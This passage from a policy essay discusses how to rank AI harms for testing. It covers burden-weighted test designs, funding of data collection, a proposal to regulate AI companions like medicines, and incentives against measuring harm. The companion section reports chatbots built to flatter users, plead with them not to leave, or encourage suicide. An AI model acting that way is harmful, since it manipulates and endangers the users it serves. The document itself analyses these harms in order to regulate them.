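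Saeri and colleagues came closer to that step when they asked experts to rate each risk with and without pragmatic countermeasures. The experts expected these measures to reduce the chance of a catastrophe by about 10 percentage points both for dangerous capabilities and for competition between developers, although the initial chance was lower for competition. A ranking by avertable risk would therefore place the two about level. However, the survey did not specify the measures, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

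Rankings based on incident records also depend heavily on the method. *AI Harmonics* ranked political and economic harm highest. Two of its researchers later co-wrote *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), which used MIT's incident data and a different index. That paper ranked physical harm, democratic harm, environmental damage, and harm to infrastructure and property highest. Its index measures how concentrated the harm is, so a category can score high because a few incidents are far worse than the rest.

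### Three designs for a test programme

Even good estimates of avertable burden leave open how much say they should have. The table shows how three designs would treat four harms.

| Harm | Burden as the only criterion | Burden as a weight on an existing list | Separate tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance about chest pain | Many hours | Some, if the list covers health advice | Many, in the track for common harms |
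| Encouragement to smoke | Depends on AI's share | None, if the list omits it | Depends on AI's share |
| Help with a biological weapon | None | A guaranteed minimum | Its own tests and thresholds |
| Wrongful arrest | Almost none | A guaranteed minimum, if listed | Its own minimum standard |

Testers who set priorities by burden alone can find harms that no usage policy mentions, but they ignore anything that has not yet made people ill. Using expected rather than past burden would include biological weapons, but their rank would depend on a probability nobody can measure. Wrongful arrests would count only for the illness they cause. This approach also favours well-recorded harms, so a failure that mainly hurts people in countries without death registers could look negligible.

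Using burden as a weight on an existing list avoids the zeros. For a list of n categories, test makers could set

weight = (1 − b) × 1/n + b × category's share of the burden

where b is the influence they give to burden, from 0 to 1. With ten categories and b = 0.5, a category with no burden still gets 5% of the weight, and one with 60% of the burden gets 35%.

This design keeps any gaps already in the list. It also rewards splitting categories, since two narrow categories get two minimum shares. The worst problem is that it combines all the results into a single average, so a model that gave dangerous help on every prompt about biological weapons would lose only 5 points out of 100 and could make them up with better health advice.

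Testers could use separate tracks, ranking common harms by avertable burden, setting capability thresholds for catastrophes and setting minimum standards for rights. A good result in one track then could not offset a failure in another. But testers would still have to decide how to divide money between the tracks, a problem that a common unit was supposed to solve. Some harms also belong in more than one track. Most cybercrime is a common harm, but a single attack on a power grid could be a catastrophe.

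A separate rights track can also become a place to put harms that nobody intends to act on. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that none of 2,182 AI safety papers named Black communities. Researchers mostly classed documented harms to Black people in health, hiring and speech recognition as bias and published the work as ethics research. Papers can protect people without naming them, and few of the safety papers dealt with catastrophic harm either. Still, the finding suggests that a rights track needs its own budget and some power to delay a release.

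Unequal treatment also belongs in the track for common harms when it affects health. Parikh and colleagues cite an algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were. In the survey they analyse, 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 17% of all adults, though the subgroup was small. An average error rate could hide a failure that mainly affects the people who use the product most.

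### Who decides, and who pays for the data?

AI companies have the conversation records and can change the models, but they lose money when a test delays a release, while the safety benefits go to everyone. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey considered developers of general-purpose AI among those most responsible for dealing with nearly all of the 24 risks, and users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Economists call it moral hazard when those who could prevent a harm do not suffer most of it.

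Standards bodies can negotiate a common list and scoring rules, but they often rely on companies for much of their expertise. Government safety institutes can test models for dangerous capabilities, but they do not run death registers or health surveys. Health agencies run both and know how to handle confidential records, but they may not understand how a model fails or what its developer could change.

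As in CHNRI, technical experts and a wider group could share the work. Health agencies would estimate burden, safety institutes would assess catastrophic risks, and companies would supply data on use and failures. A public body that included patients and people affected by AI decisions would then divide the budget between the tracks and publish its reasons. Its members could be wrong, but outsiders would know whose values the weights reflect.

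Parikh and colleagues suggest collecting some of the data at modest cost by adding questions about AI to existing surveys, such as the EU's surveys of the digital economy. Long studies that link AI use to illness would cost much more. Parikh and colleagues compare AI companies to drug companies, which must monitor their products after they go on sale, and argue that AI companies have a similar responsibility to support independent research. A levy on developers could fund this research without letting them choose the studies.

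### Regulating AI companions like medicines

*From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy brief from the American think tank the Brookings Institution, is the most developed proposal to apply public health regulation to a type of chatbot. It covers AI companions, including the companion features of general chatbots, and distinguishes three layers of harm. First, companions lack safeguards against encouraging suicide or sexually exploiting children. Second, companies design companions to keep users engaged, for example by having them flatter users or plead with users not to leave. Third, companions may stop children from learning social skills and erode adults' social skills.

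American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Bernstein wants them to consider its actual effect on health instead. Before launching an AI companion, a company would have to show that it has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. An agency could also order recalls of products already on sale. That agency could be the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Trade Commission or a new body.

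A recall can be temporary. Carmakers fix some defects with remote software updates, and a chatbot company could do the same. Bernstein argues that proposed bans on companions for minors are really recalls, since companies could bring back a redesigned product. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, also calls for a federal strategy centred on public health, child safety and emotional well-being.

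The three layers differ in how easy they are to test. Testers can check safeguards with simulated conversations and measure excessive use from app records. Showing that a companion does not displace relationships could take years, and the product would change in the meantime. Bernstein points out that more than a third of drug applications to the FDA first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and that most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. But drug companies know which trial results the FDA will accept, and there is no comparable test for whether a companion displaces relationships.

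The third layer could still be the largest. Bernstein cites evidence that poor social connection raises the risk of heart disease by 29%. If companions made an extra 0.1% of the world's people lonely (an invented figure) and the link is causal, they would account for about 56,000 DALYs a year from heart disease alone, more than either of the larger harms in the worked example. Bernstein argues that companions are making loneliness worse, but the trials so far have mostly found no effect or a small benefit. The possible harm is a good reason to fund longer studies, but a weaker reason to keep a product off the market until it passes a test that nobody has designed yet.

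A ban could also do harm. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that a ban would cut young people off from support available at any hour. A regulator would therefore need an estimate of net harm.

### When it pays not to measure

Ranking by measured harm can penalise the companies that look for it. Suppose two chatbots each harm 1,000 users a year. One company surveys its users and finds 600 cases. The other does no survey, and journalists report 20. A regulator who allocated scrutiny in proportion to these counts would give the first company thirty times as much, and its managers might well cancel the next survey.

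OpenAI's decision to publish how many of its users show signs of suicidal intent could have a similar effect. Researchers used the figure to estimate harm across the industry, while critics had less evidence about competitors that had published nothing.

Bernstein proposes mandatory reporting, and notes that companies already collect usage data for advertising and training. The threat of a recall should also encourage them to keep good records, but if they have to report only the harms they know about, they might avoid internal research that could trigger a recall. The law would have to specify what companies must measure, such as hours of use and the rate of bad responses in conversations about suicide, and let independent auditors check the results.

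Regulators could also assign a high default estimate to any company that provides no data. If the default were 1,500 cases a year, the second company could lower its figure by measuring its true total of 1,000. A company that suspected it was harming 3,000 users would still prefer to provide no data, so regulators would also have to conduct audits.

Company records are also limited to people who use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. To estimate how much of a disease AI causes, researchers also need to know how often non-users get it, and no AI company has those records.
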